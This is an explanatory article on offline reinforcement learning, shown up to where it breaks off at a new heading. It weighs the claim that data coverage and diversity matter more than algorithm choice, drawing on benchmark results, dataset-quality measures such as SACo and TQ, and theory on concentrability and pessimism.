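# Dataset construction versus algorithm design in offline learning

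## Learning from a fixed dataset, and what the claim says

Offline learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions from existing records and cannot gather more during training. The records might be a hospital's treatment histories, the logs of a robot arm or the inputs of a person playing a video game. Imitation learning copies the behaviour in the records. Offline reinforcement learning also uses a score of how well each recorded attempt went, and aims to do better than whoever produced the records. Researchers have proposed many algorithms for both, but a recurring claim in the field is that the choice of algorithm matters less than the coverage and diversity of the data. Coverage is how far the records include the situations a good decision-maker would meet and the actions it would take, and diversity is how varied the records are. If the claim is right,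 much of the progress researchers have measured comes from how they build datasets.

### States, actions and values

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a series of steps. At each step the learner is in a state s (a robot's joint angles, say), takes an action a, receives a numerical reward r, and moves to the next state s′. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually weighted by a discount factor γ just below 1 so that later rewards count a little less, as in r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or probabilities over actions, to every state, and the goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return. Many algorithms look for it by estimating a value function Q(s, a), the expected return after taking action a in state s and following a given policy from then on. Given correct values for the best policy, the learner can act optimally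 by taking the highest-valued action in each state.

An online learner gathers its own experience by acting. *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial by Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), defines the offline problem as one where the learner cannot do this and has to find the best policy it can from a static set of transitions (s, a, r, s′). The behaviour policy is whatever chose the recorded actions, such as a person, a script or a half-trained program, and its form is often unknown. Offline learning is appealing in medicine, where clinicians would not let a partly trained policy treat patients.

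If the dataset contains nothing from the parts of the task where rewards are high, the learner may have no way to discover them. Levine and colleagues set this problem aside in a few lines because an algorithm can do nothing about it. They then assume that the dataset covers the high-reward regions adequately, though they note that defining "adequately" was an open problem. The assumption is reasonable for a tutorial on algorithms, but it leaves out the question of coverage, which advocates of better data want to discuss.

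### Why an offline learner cannot correct itself

Even when the data contains good episodes, a subtler problem remains. For example, suppose a robot walks down a corridor to a junction, where it turns left or right. It earns no reward for walking, 1 for turning left and 0 for turning right, and either turn ends the episode. In every recorded episode, the robot turned left.

Q-learning, a standard way of computing values, keeps a table with one entry per state-action pair and works through the recorded transitions, moving each entry towards a target:

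Q(s, a) ← r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

At the end of an episode the target is r. Suppose γ is 0.9 and every entry starts at 5. The entry for turning left at the junction moves to 1, which is correct. No transition in the data updates the entry for turning right, so it stays at 5. The entry for walking down the corridor then becomes 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, although the best achievable value is 0.9, so the error has spread to an action that is in the data. The finished policy turns right and earns nothing, even though every episode it learned from earned 1.

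An online learner with the same table would turn right once, receive a reward of 0 and lower the entry, but the offline learner cannot make that turn.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, called this extrapolation error, meaning error in the estimated value of actions that the dataset does not contain. They proved that the corridor example is typical of Q-learning with a table. On a fixed dataset, Q-learning converges to the correct values of a different task, in which every unrecorded action ends the episode with a reward equal to its initial table entry. Starting every entry at 0 would solve the robot's problem, but tasks of realistic size need a neural network instead of a table. The network estimates the value of an unrecorded action from its fit to other actions. These estimates are sometimes too high and sometimes too low,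 and taking the maximum selects the ones that are too high.

The damage can be large. Fujimoto and colleagues trained two copies of DDPG, an algorithm for continuous control, on the same growing stream of data from a simulated one-legged hopper. One copy chose the actions, while the other only learned from the recorded data. The passive copy did much worse in every trial. The researchers also recorded a million transitions with heavy random noise in the actions to spread the data widely. A learner trained on those still produced highly unstable value estimates, so varied data does not always solve the problem. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) adds that when all the data came from a single behaviour policy, even the algorithms designed for fixed datasets failed to outperform that policy.

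### The algorithms

The algorithms differ mainly in how they treat unrecorded actions. Behaviour cloning avoids the issue by using ordinary supervised learning to predict the recorded action from the state, without estimating values, so the policy is usually about as good as the data. A common variant clones only the best episodes, such as the top tenth by return. A small mistake by a cloned policy can lead to an unfamiliar state where more mistakes follow. Levine and colleagues cite a bound showing that if a cloned policy has error rate ε on the recorded states, its mistakes over an episode of H steps can grow as H²ε. They grow only as Hε for a learner that can collect correct actions in the states it reaches itself.

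DQN and TD3 come from online learning. DQN fits a neural network to the Q-learning target above and suits tasks with a short list of possible actions. TD3 handles continuous actions such as motor torques. One network proposes an action and two others estimate its value, and TD3 uses the lower estimate to reduce overestimation. Either method can run on a fixed dataset with data collection switched off, but apart from TD3's use of the lower estimate, neither has any protection against errors on actions missing from the dataset.

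Purpose-built offline methods keep the policy near the data or make departures from the data look unattractive, an approach called pessimism. BCQ trains a model to generate actions like the recorded ones and picks the highest-valued among those. TD3+BC is TD3 plus a penalty for straying from the recorded action. CQL lowers the value estimates of actions that the data do not support. CRR clones selectively, copying recorded actions that its value function rates well. IQL estimates how good the better recorded actions are without estimating the value of unrecorded ones. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) describes ReBRAC as TD3+BC plus a set of specific design choices. These include a deeper value network and separate penalties for the policy and the value function, so it is hard to separate a new algorithm from good engineering.

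Other methods use sequence models. Decision Transformer models an episode much as a language model models a sentence, and predicts the next action from the history so far and a target return that the user sets. Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT) predicts several actions at a time for robot manipulation, which leaves fewer points at which errors can compound.

### What a benchmark contains

Comparing these methods requires shared data and a way to test the finished policy. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) supplied both in *D4RL*, which is still the default benchmark. Each task pairs a recorded dataset, typically of a million steps, with a simulator for testing the trained policy. The researchers chose simulators as a compromise, because real logs don't record what would have followed an action that nobody took.

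Several D4RL tasks share one simulator and differ only in the recordings. For the simulated walking robots, the "random" data come from an untrained policy and the "medium" data from a policy whose training Fu and colleagues stopped early. "Medium-replay" contains everything the learner experienced on the way to that level, and "medium-expert" is half expert episodes and half worse ones. For a simulated hand, the data also include recordings of human demonstrators. The maze tasks test stitching, which means combining parts of different episodes into a better path than any single episode contains. For example, a learner given one recorded path from A to B and another from B to C should manage to get from A to C.

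Because returns differ in scale from task to task, Fu and colleagues report a normalised score:

score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

A policy that acts at random scores 0 and a reference "expert" scores 100. In the simple mazes, the expert is the controller that collected the data, and for the walking robots it is a policy trained online. Omi and colleagues instead use the dataset's average return as the reference, so a full score in their study means matching the data. The same policy can therefore earn quite different scores under different conventions.

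D4RL's original software is no longer maintained, but it has two successors. *Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues, 2026) presents a library of 338 datasets with about 55 million steps, including the D4RL tasks, re-recorded on current simulators. Each dataset comes with the settings and random seeds needed to reproduce it. The new recordings are not identical to the old ones. Minari also has a separate collection of walking-robot datasets, whose reference experts are stronger than D4RL's (by a factor of 1.49 for one two-legged walker), so a score of 100 there means a higher return than a score of 100 in D4RL.

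*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) changed the task by using datasets without rewards, 85 in all, across eight types of environment. The learner must learn to reach any state from any other, and its score is its success rate on five test goals per task. Park and colleagues adjusted the difficulty of tasks and datasets to show differences between algorithms. As a rule of thumb, they wanted each type of environment to include a task on which the best method at the time succeeded 20 to 30% of the time. OGBench also has single-task versions with rewards added, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) uses 50 of these as its standard test of ordinary offline reinforcement learning.

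### Where the idea came from

The preference for data over algorithms began in research on text. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, Banko and Brill (2001) trained four simple learners to choose between words that writers confuse, such as "to", "two" and "too". They used up to a billion words of training text, a thousand times more than earlier work on the problem. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of corpus size and was still rising at a billion words. They suggested that the field reconsider how it divided time and money between developing algorithms and corpora.

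Correctly labelled data was easy to get for their task, because any well-edited text already contains the right answers. When they had their classifiers label the extra text automatically, the gains did not last. Accuracy on "then" and "than" rose from 96.2% with a million correctly labelled words to 97.2% after adding 100 million machine-labelled ones, but fell to 95.9% with 500 million. Curran and Osborne (2002), in *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates*, found that even in a billion words, the estimated frequencies of some words never stabilised. They concluded that the statistical modelling still needed attention.

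The best-known form of the idea comes from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), in which the Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira wrote that simple models with a lot of data "trump more elaborate models based on less data". One of their examples was a program that fills holes in photographs with pieces of other photographs. It did poorly with thousands of pictures to draw on and quite well with millions. But their claim compares models that differ in both complexity and amount of data, so it doesn't rule out that an elaborate model with a lot of data would do better still.

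For these writers, better data mostly meant more data, an idea that applies poorly to control. A million recordings of the robot turning left would not improve the estimated value of turning right any more than ten would. When Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) brought the idea to offline reinforcement learning in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, they changed how the data was collected. They found that plain TD3 could match or beat purpose-built offline methods on data from reward-free exploration. Their title has become a slogan, but their conclusion is milder. In the abstract, they call data generation "as important as" algorithmic advances, not more important.

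### Three claims that share a slogan

People who repeat the slogan may mean that better data improve the learned policy more than better algorithms do, that the data decide which algorithm wins, or that benchmark scores mainly reflect how the datasets were designed. Each claim needs different evidence. A small part of the baseline results from Younis and colleagues shows how one claim can hold when another doesn't. The task is hammering a nail with the simulated hand. The simulator stays the same, but the recordings come from human demonstrators, a trained expert policy, or a policy that imitates a mix of the two ("cloned").

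| Recordings | Cloning | Cloning, best 10% | TD3+BC | AWAC | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 15.4 | 10.4 | 6.6 | 27.6 | 0.3 | 11.6 |
| Cloned | 14.8 | 17.4 | 2.1 | 6.5 | 0.3 | 27.6 |
| Expert | 131.5 | 132.9 | 102.5 | 132.6 | 0.3 | 133.4 |

(AWAC, like CRR, is a form of cloning that favours recorded actions with high estimated value.)

The claim that better data improve the policy more than a better algorithm does is about the relative size of two effects, which depends on the algorithm one starts from. Starting from plain cloning, replacing human recordings with expert ones adds 116 points, while no change of algorithm in any row adds more than 13. Starting from CQL, changing the algorithm on the expert data adds 133 points, and changing the data adds nothing. CQL's constant score of 0.3 may well be due to poor settings, in which case the comparison depends on whether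 settings count as part of the algorithm. Improving the data this way also requires already having an expert to record.

If the data decide which algorithm wins, the rankings should change from one dataset to another. AWAC leads on the human recordings but falls far behind IQL on the cloned ones. Each figure is an average over three training runs, taken at the best checkpoint, so only the wide gaps are reliable. The same pattern appears in a much larger study by Omi and colleagues, who trained more than 160,000 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets. No algorithm dominated, and the leaders differed substantially between environments. They also found that tuning alone can change the rankings. On 49 datasets, IQL overtook BCQ once both had well-chosen settings, so the winner depends on tuning as well as on the data. And if the winner does change with the dataset, choosing the right algorithm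 improves results, which counts against the careless version of the slogan, that algorithms hardly matter.

The claim about benchmark scores is about the benchmarks themselves, so it could be true of D4RL even if it doesn't hold in a hospital or a factory. Fu and colleagues made an early version of it about D4RL's predecessors, whose data came mostly from policies trained by reinforcement learning. They warned that such data can give "a misleading sense of progress". The hammering results show how that could happen. Plain cloning, AWAC and IQL score within two points of each other on the expert row, so users of a benchmark made only of that row might conclude that the algorithm makes little difference. But on the cloned row, IQL scores nearly twice as high as plain cloning and more than four times as high as AWAC.

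## Coverage, diversity, quality and size of a dataset

The three sets of hammering recordings differ in several ways, so we can't tell from the scores alone which difference mattered. For example, the expert policy hits the nail more reliably than the human demonstrators, but probably in fewer different ways. "Better data" can refer to any of four properties. Size is the number of recorded transitions. Trajectory quality is the average return of the recorded episodes, scaled between a poor and an expert policy. Diversity includes all variety, useful or not, while coverage includes only the states and actions that a good policy would meet.

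A dataset's size is easy to measure from the file, and measuring its diversity requires only a rule for when two recordings count as different. Coverage is harder to measure because it depends on what a good policy would do, which is what training is meant to determine.

### Where the properties come apart

A dataset can be diverse by almost any measure and still contain nothing about the goal. Suppose a robot wanders at random through a room, and the only way to its goal is a narrow corridor. After enough wandering, the data contain every position in the room combined with every action, but if the robot never entered the corridor, they contain nothing beyond the room. *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Schweighofer, Radler and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar example, a door, to explain why acting randomly is not the same as exploring. Its data show the effect in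 MountainCar, a standard test task in which a car in a valley has to swing back and forth to gain enough speed to reach a flag. This takes long runs of the same action, which random driving rarely produces. The random datasets contained only about a quarter as many distinct state-action pairs as the recordings of a learning agent's whole training run.

A narrow expert dataset, by contrast, covers one good policy completely but has only one action for each state. This is enough for behaviour cloning, provided it copies accurately. A method that learns values has no evidence about other actions, so it can make the same mistake as the robot at the junction. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020), a practitioners' guide, warns that it is very difficult to outperform a deterministic policy using only its own logs.

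Which dataset trains the better policy can depend on how accurately the policy copies the data. Lei, Cheng and Tao (2025), in *State Diversity Matters in Offline Behavior Distillation*, compared D4RL's medium-expert data with its medium-replay data, which come from worse policies but contain a wider range of states. They replaced the recorded actions with those of an already trained policy, so that the datasets differed mainly in their states. For a simulated two-legged walker, policies trained directly on the relabelled data scored 107.2 with the medium-expert states and 84.6 with the medium-replay ones. The order reversed when they compressed each dataset into a tiny synthetic one and trained on that, with scores of 42.1 for medium-expert and 55.0 for medium-replay. A policy trained on the compressed data fits the original less closely, so it strays from the expert's path and has to act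 well in the states around it. Lei and colleagues saw the same reversal in ordinary training on two of three robots, while the training error was still high.

Size is the easiest property to inflate. In LavaGap, a small grid task, Schweighofer and colleagues' expert datasets hold 100,000 transitions but only about 112 distinct state-action pairs, so the average pair appears nearly 900 times. Repeats help a learner estimate the average outcome when outcomes are random, but they add no new information in a deterministic task. Returns don't reveal this repetition. *Putting Data at the Centre of Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares two published datasets for the same StarCraft battle and finds heavy repetition in one.

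Random actions are an easy way to get diverse data in a small task, but they work less well when actions can be combined in many ways. Five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions in every state. *Learning Partial Action Replacement in Offline MARL* (2026) points out that a dataset can represent each agent's own actions well and still lack most of the combinations. Robots with several joints present a similar problem, and many random movements also end the episode early by making the robot fall. Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2021), in *Measuring Data Quality for Dataset Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, collected published results for three simulated robots with random data. Offline algorithms improved on the data's average return by a factor of almost 16 for a running cheetah and about 4.5 for a walker, but hardly at all for a hopper. The cheetah task doesn't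 end when the robot falls, which may partly explain its larger improvement.

### SACo and TQ

Schweighofer and colleagues proposed two measures that put numbers on parts of this. State-action coverage, or SACo, counts distinct pairs:

SACo(D) = u(D) / u(D_ref)

Here u(D) is the number of unique state-action pairs in dataset D, and D_ref is a reference dataset of the same size from the same task. As the reference they used everything an online DQN learner recorded during training, which they expected to be the most varied. TQ is trajectory quality:

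TQ(D) = (ḡ(D) − ḡ(D_min)) / (ḡ(D_expert) − ḡ(D_min))

where ḡ is the average return of a dataset's episodes, D_min comes from a minimal policy (they used a random one) and D_expert from an expert.

For example, suppose the reference dataset contains 60 unique state-action pairs, and the average return is 2 for a random policy and 10 for an expert. An expert dataset with 12 unique pairs has a SACo of 12/60 = 0.2 and a TQ of 1. A random dataset with 45 unique pairs has a SACo of 0.75 and a TQ of 0. The reference dataset has a SACo of 1, and if its average return is 6, its TQ is 0.5.

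Both measures can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. The random LavaGap datasets have a SACo of about 1.35 because they are more varied than the reference. TQ can be negative even for a dataset labeled "expert", so a dataset's name is not a reliable guide to its quality. One such dataset, for the game Space Invaders, has a slightly negative TQ because its episodes averaged 2.28 points, while random play averaged 2.83.

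Despite its name, SACo measures diversity in the sense used here, not coverage. The random dataset's SACo is 0.75 whether its 45 pairs include all 12 of the expert's or lack the one that leads into the corridor.

The count is a stand-in for a quantity from information theory. Let ρ(s, a) be a policy's occupancy, the share of its time that it spends on each state-action pair. The occupancy entropy, H(ρ) = −Σ ρ(s, a) log ρ(s, a), is highest when the policy visits every possible pair equally often. Schweighofer and colleagues start from the entropy of whole transitions, which splits into two parts:

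H(s, a, r, s′) = Σ ρ(s, a) · H(r, s′ | s, a) + H(ρ)

The sum on the right measures the randomness in how the task responds to an action. In a deterministic task it is zero, which leaves only the occupancy entropy.

The entropy of a dataset with u distinct pairs is at most log u, so the exponential of the entropy, an effective number of equally common pairs, is at most u. SACo uses this upper limit. The effective number can be much smaller than u. If one of the expert's 12 pairs makes up 89% of the data and the other 11 make up 1% each, the entropy (in natural logarithms) is 0.61 and the effective number is only 1.8. When Schweighofer and colleagues repeated their analysis with entropy in place of counts, they found a similar overall pattern, but the datasets' values were closer together and harder to tell apart.

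### The experiment on 150 datasets

To see how the two properties affect learning, they recorded data in six tasks: CartPole and MountainCar, two small grid worlds and two simplified arcade games. They collected the data in five ways:

- random actions
- a trained expert
- a mixture of 80% random and 20% expert data
- a "noisy" expert that acts randomly 20% of the time
- a "replay" of everything the expert recorded while learning

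Five random seeds for each combination gave 150 datasets. Each has 100,000 transitions, or 2 million for the arcade games. Nine algorithms were trained five times on every dataset, which produced 6,750 policies. The algorithms were behaviour cloning, DQN and two variants of it, two methods that estimate the behaviour policy's action values and choose the action with the highest estimate, and the constrained methods BCQ, CQL and CRR.

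The LavaGap results show the main pattern. A score of 1 means that a policy performs as well as the best policy from online training. The SACo and TQ values are calculated from averages over the five seeds.

| Data | SACo | TQ | Cloning | DQN | CRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.35 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.91 | 1.09 |
| Mixed | 1.32 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 1.06 | 1.11 |
| Replay | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
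| Noisy | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Expert | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.60 |

Cloning needs high TQ, DQN needs high SACo, and CRR works when either is high. Across all 150 datasets, cloning's performance correlated at 0.97 with TQ and only 0.12 with SACo. The high correlation with TQ follows almost by definition, since a faithful copy of a policy gets the same return as the policy. DQN's performance correlated at −0.17 with TQ and 0.60 with SACo. The constrained methods had positive correlations with both, from 0.26 to 0.37 for TQ and from 0.38 to 0.69 for SACo. TQ and SACo were almost uncorrelated with each other, at 0.03, so each provides information the other doesn't.

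Variety also helps the constrained methods, since CRR's correlation with SACo, 0.69, is higher than DQN's. But DQN does unusually badly without variety. On the expert data for the grid worlds and arcade games, it never averaged more than 0.12, while CRR averaged between 0.54 and 0.82.

The two measures don't capture everything that matters. In LavaGap, the replay and noisy datasets have almost the same SACo and TQ, but DQN scored 0.91 on one and 0.57 on the other. Scores on the noisy data varied a lot between datasets, so some of that gap may be due to chance. Constrained methods do adequately with either property on average across tasks, but CQL never scored above 0.65 on LavaGap with any of the five kinds of data.

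The study also can't show whether more data would make up for less variety, because all the datasets for a task are the same size. The 150 datasets come from only six tasks, so the correlations rest on fewer than 150 independent cases. All six tasks have a short list of possible actions. Schweighofer and colleagues describe the tasks as deterministic, but the arcade games repeat the previous action with a probability of 0.1, so the link between SACo and transition entropy is only approximate in those games.

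The scoring is generous too. The researchers tested each algorithm at 500 points during training, averaged the five runs at each point and kept the highest average. A hospital or factory couldn't choose a policy this way, because it would have to try every candidate. The random MountainCar episodes had an average return of −200.00, the score for never reaching the flag, and DQN trained on them still scored 0.42. Choosing the best checkpoint may account for part of that score.

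### What a count of pairs misses

Counting distinct state-action pairs works poorly when states and actions are continuous. Two measurements of a robot's joints are almost never identical, so nearly every pair is unique and the count is roughly the size of the dataset. The usual remedy is to divide each variable's range into bins. But the two-legged walker has 17 state variables and 6 motor torques, so even two bins per variable give about 8.4 million cells (2²³), far more than the million steps in the dataset. Bins that coarse would also treat very different postures as the same.

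Schweighofer and colleagues applied a binned version of state-action coverage (SACo) to D4RL's walking-robot tasks, using published scores. The performance of behavioural cloning still tracked trajectory quality (TQ), but the offline learning algorithms came close to online performance only when the data included a large share of expert episodes. They suspect that useful behaviour occupies a small part of the state-action space in these tasks, so most of the variety in the data does not help. Swazinna and colleagues tried a simpler measure, the volume of the box between the lowest and highest recorded value of each state variable, and found no relation to performance. This measure can overstate coverage, because two small clusters of data in opposite corners of the state space would give the box its maximum volume.

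Variety in a dataset is more useful when most of it is relevant to the task. In *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality*, van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang (2025) applied SACo and TQ to job-shop scheduling, the problem of assigning operations to machines so that all the work finishes as early as possible. They trained their own method, a relative of CQL, on schedules from simple dispatching rules, a genetic algorithm, both together, and random choices. The gap is how much longer the resulting schedules take than the best known ones.

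| Training schedules | SACo | TQ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatching rules | 1.00 | 0.58 | 12.3% |
| Genetic algorithm | 2.96 | 0.89 | 13.1% |
| Both | 3.96 | 0.81 | 11.3% |
| Random | 7.70 | 0.58 | 10.7% |

Random schedules produced the best policy. Across these and some further datasets, SACo had a rank correlation of −0.946 with the gap, while TQ had no significant correlation with it. Dataset size explains part of this, because the random dataset had 100 schedules per problem and the dispatching rules supplied only 16. But the genetic algorithm supplied 200, and its data had less than half the SACo of the random data.

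Van Remmerden and colleagues attribute the benefit of random data to two features of scheduling. Every step earns a reward that reflects the true objective, and every schedule has the same number of steps, so even a random one reaches the late stages of the problem. To test this, they gave each training schedule a 10% chance of ending at every step. The gap rose to 39.1% with random data and 27.4% with the dispatching rules, so random data went from best to worst. Without the early endings, random data had led by only 0.3 percentage points in this smaller test, which is within the spread between runs. The benefit also depends on the algorithm, since IQL, which avoids estimating unrecorded actions, did worst on the random schedules.

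### Measures based on returns and similarity

A company with several logs and the budget for one project needs to know which log would repay the effort. For this purpose, Swazinna and colleagues proposed estimated relative return improvement, which compares the best recorded return with the average:

ERI = (max return − mean return) / mean return

A log with an average return of 40 and a best episode return of 100 has an ERI of 1.5. To compute their other indicator, estimated action stochasticity, they fitted a model of the behaviour policy and averaged the spread of its predicted actions across states. They combined the two indicators by averaging each dataset's ranks on them, with double weight on ERI, and compared all three measures with how much published algorithms had improved on the data.

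| Rank correlation with actual improvement | ERI | Stochasticity | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 industrial-control datasets | 0.91 | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| 12 D4RL datasets | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.85 |

The low correlation for stochasticity in industrial control comes from a group of datasets whose behaviour policy performed worse than random actions. Without that group, the correlation is 0.83. The figures for ERI may be inflated, because ERI and actual improvement are both differences from the mean return divided by that mean, so a low mean raises both. A high ERI also doesn't guarantee a good policy, since a learner that goes from a return of 5 to 20 improves more in relative terms than one that goes from 80 to 100.

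ERI depends on a single episode, which may be a fluke. *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting* (2023) instead uses the positive-sided variance, the average squared amount by which returns exceed their mean. Suppose 999 episodes earn 10 and one earns 100. The ERI is 8.9 and the positive-sided variance is about 8. If 200 of the 1,000 episodes earn 100 and the rest earn 10, the ERI falls to 2.6 but the positive-sided variance rises to about 1,037. The dataset with 200 good episodes is surely better to learn from.

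Asadulaev, Karray and Takac (2025), in *Expert or not?*, use the Bellman–Wasserstein distance to measure how far a dataset's recorded actions are from random ones. They estimate the values of the behaviour policy, then match recorded actions with random actions in the same states, scoring each match by the distance between the two actions and the estimated value of the random one. They report that computing this measure is about ten times faster than training a policy. On D4RL's walking robots, it correlated more strongly than simpler measures with the average score of seven offline algorithms. For each robot, however, it ranks the five standard datasets in the same order as average reward does. Both wrongly rank the hopper's medium data above its medium-replay data, although the algorithms averaged 62 on the former and 76 on the latter. A measure of quality is likely to make this kind of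 error when the more varied dataset is the more useful one.

For robot demonstrations, Sirigiri, de Lara and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity You Can Actually Measure*, replace exact matching with degrees of similarity, which avoids the problem of bins. They score the similarity of every pair of n demonstrations from 0 to 1, arrange the scores in a matrix, divide it by n and calculate the entropy of its eigenvalues λ:

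H = −Σ λ ln λ

The exponential of H, known as the Vendi score, measures the effective number of different demonstrations. Four identical demonstrations score 1, four completely dissimilar ones score 4, and two pairs of duplicates score 2.

In simulated tasks, the entropy of the training set correlated with the robot's success rate at 0.74 to 1.00. But these training sets also differed in size, and adding demonstrations tends to raise both entropy and success. When sets of the same size were compared, the results were mixed. Demonstrations chosen for diversity clearly beat randomly chosen ones on a can-moving task. On a harder task, they were no better, or slightly worse, when the sets were small. On three of four tasks with a real robot arm, a diverse subset beat the full dataset, so extra demonstrations can be redundant or harmful. All the demonstrations were successful, and Sirigiri and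 colleagues note that diversity is no substitute for quality, or for having enough similar examples of each behaviour.

These measures describe a whole dataset, but a few transitions may determine what a learner can do with it. In the corridor example, one recorded passage to the goal could be more useful than thousands of steps around the room. *CODS* (2026) looks for such transitions by training a value function on a small random sample, adding the transitions where the estimate is furthest from its target, and repeating. It retrains each time because a transition's usefulness changes as the value estimates improve. *Fewer May Be Better* (2025) instead picks a subset whose effect on the network's updates approximates that of the full dataset.

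A check that compares the data with a particular policy comes closest to measuring coverage. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example on a 10-by-10 grid. A learner trains a policy on 5,000 episodes of random movement, and three checks reweight the data to resemble what that policy would do. If a few transitions need very large weights, the data provide little information about the policy, however many episodes there are. The random data fail all three checks. Adding 200 episodes, collected by running the policy with some random actions near the thinly covered regions, triples the effective sample size to 312, cuts the extreme weights by a factor of five, and allows the data to pass. The weights are closely related to the concentrability coefficient, which theorists use to work out when offline learning can succeed. This coefficient is the largest ratio of how often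 a policy visits a state-action pair to how often the data contain it.

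## What theory proves about coverage

The concentrability coefficient of a policy π compares its occupancy, d(s, a), with μ(s, a), the share of the dataset that consists of the same state-action pair:

C(π) = max over (s, a) of d(s, a) / μ(s, a)

A coefficient of 1 means the data match the policy's own behaviour. A coefficient of 50 means the policy visits some pair 50 times as often as it appears in the data. If the policy uses a pair that is missing from the data, the coefficient is infinite.

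Theorists use the coefficient in two forms. All-policy concentrability is the largest coefficient of any policy, so it is small only if the data cover everything any policy could reach. Single-policy concentrability is the coefficient of the optimal policy alone. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* notes that nobody can therefore compute it exactly from a dataset.

### How coverage enters an error bound

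Suppose a task consists of ten choices between left and right. Every sequence of choices leads to a different state, and only one of the 1,024 sequences earns a reward. The optimal policy reaches the final state-action pair of that sequence in every episode, but random actions reach it with a probability of only 1/1,024, so the coefficient for random data is 1,024. If a tenth of the episodes follow the correct sequence, each state-action pair in it makes up at least a tenth of the data for its step, and the coefficient is at most 10.

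| Data | Coefficient, correct path only | Coefficient, all policies |
|---|---|---|
| All random | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| One tenth correct, the rest random | 9.9 | 1,138 |
| All correct | 1 | infinite |

Adding correct episodes improves single-policy coverage about a hundredfold. All-policy coverage gets slightly worse, because fewer random episodes are left to cover the other paths.

A typical error bound shows what these numbers cost. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, derive one for estimating the return of a policy from n independent transitions:

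error ≲ V / (1 − γ) · √( C · log(|F| / δ) / n )

Here V is the largest possible return, γ is the discount factor, and F is the function class, the set of value functions the learner can choose from. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ, and ≲ leaves out a constant factor. Coverage and sample size appear only as the ratio C/n, so a dataset with a coefficient of 1,024 has to be about 100 times as large as one with a coefficient of 9.9 to get the same guarantee. The size of the function class matters much less, since squaring the number of candidate functions roughly doubles the data required.

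The coefficient also depends on the task. If each of the ten choices earned its own reward and both options led to the same next place, random data would contain the right action half the time at every step, and the coefficient would be 2. Importance sampling doesn't benefit from this because it evaluates a policy by reweighting whole episodes. It gives a weight of 1,024 to an episode that matches all ten choices and 0 to every other episode, so its error bound contains the factor 1,024 even in the easier task. Jiang and Xie call this the curse of horizon, and methods that learn a value for each state avoid it.

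### What no algorithm can recover

The robot in the corridor turned left at the junction in every recorded episode. If turning left earns 0.5, and turning right earns 1 in one environment and 0 in another, both environments produce the same dataset, however many episodes it contains. An algorithm that turns right with probability p loses 0.5 × (1 − p) on average in the environment where right is better and 0.5 × p in the other. At least one of these losses is 0.25 or more, so no algorithm can do well in both.

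The data are identical in these two environments, but the coefficient of the optimal policy is 1 in the first and infinite in the second. In the first, where the data cover the best policy, an algorithm that always turns left is optimal. In the second, it does as well as the best policy that the data cover, which is the most an offline learner can guarantee without further assumptions.

One such assumption is that the missing action resembles recorded ones. Jiang and Xie show that if the value function is a weighted sum of known features, the data need to vary only in the features that the policy's behaviour involves. An estimate can then be accurate even when the coefficient is infinite. But the algorithm's designer supplies this assumption, and if it is wrong, it causes extrapolation error.

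### How pessimism lowers the requirement

Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, show why a learner needs pessimism even when the data are nearly all good. Their example has two options, with average rewards of 1 and 0 and random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The dataset contains N − 1 trials of the better option and a single trial of the worse one, so the single-policy coefficient is barely above 1. A learner that picks the option with the higher recorded average will sometimes be fooled by a lucky result in the single trial. Chen and colleagues prove that this costs it at least 0.075 on average, however large N is. (For large N the actual figure is about 0.16.)

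The pessimistic rule subtracts a penalty from each average before comparing them:

b(a) = √( 2 log(4A / δ) / N(a) )

A is the number of options and N(a) is the number of times option a appears. With 1,000 trials and δ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.09 for the better option and 2.96 for the worse one. The worse option's single trial would have to come out at almost 3.9 for the learner to choose it, which happens in fewer than one in 10,000 datasets.

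The proof explains why covering one good option is enough. With high probability, every option's true value lies within b of its recorded average. The learner picks the option with the highest penalised average, so

true value of choice ≥ its penalised average ≥ penalised average of best option ≥ true value of best option − 2b(best option)

The loss is at most twice the penalty on the best option. Uncertainty about the other options doesn't affect this bound, because it can only make them look worse. The best option appears about N/C times in N samples, where C is the single-policy coefficient, so the bound shrinks in proportion to √(C/N). The learner doesn't need C as an input.

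The same idea applies to tasks with many steps. Chen and colleagues describe a method that subtracts a penalty in every value update, with larger penalties for rarer state-action pairs, and keeps every estimate at or above zero. In the original corridor task, the unrecorded right turn would get a value of 0.

Older guarantees required all-policy coverage. For the ten-choice dataset with a tenth of its episodes correct, pessimism reduces the relevant coefficient from 1,138 to 9.9, so a given guarantee requires about 115 times less data, other things being equal. This gain comes from algorithm design, because the dataset is the same in both cases. However, the gain is in what theorists can guarantee, and a method without pessimism may do better in practice than its guarantee. Pessimistic methods can also do better than these theorems predict, and some learn good policies even from wrong rewards.

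### Why good coverage is not enough

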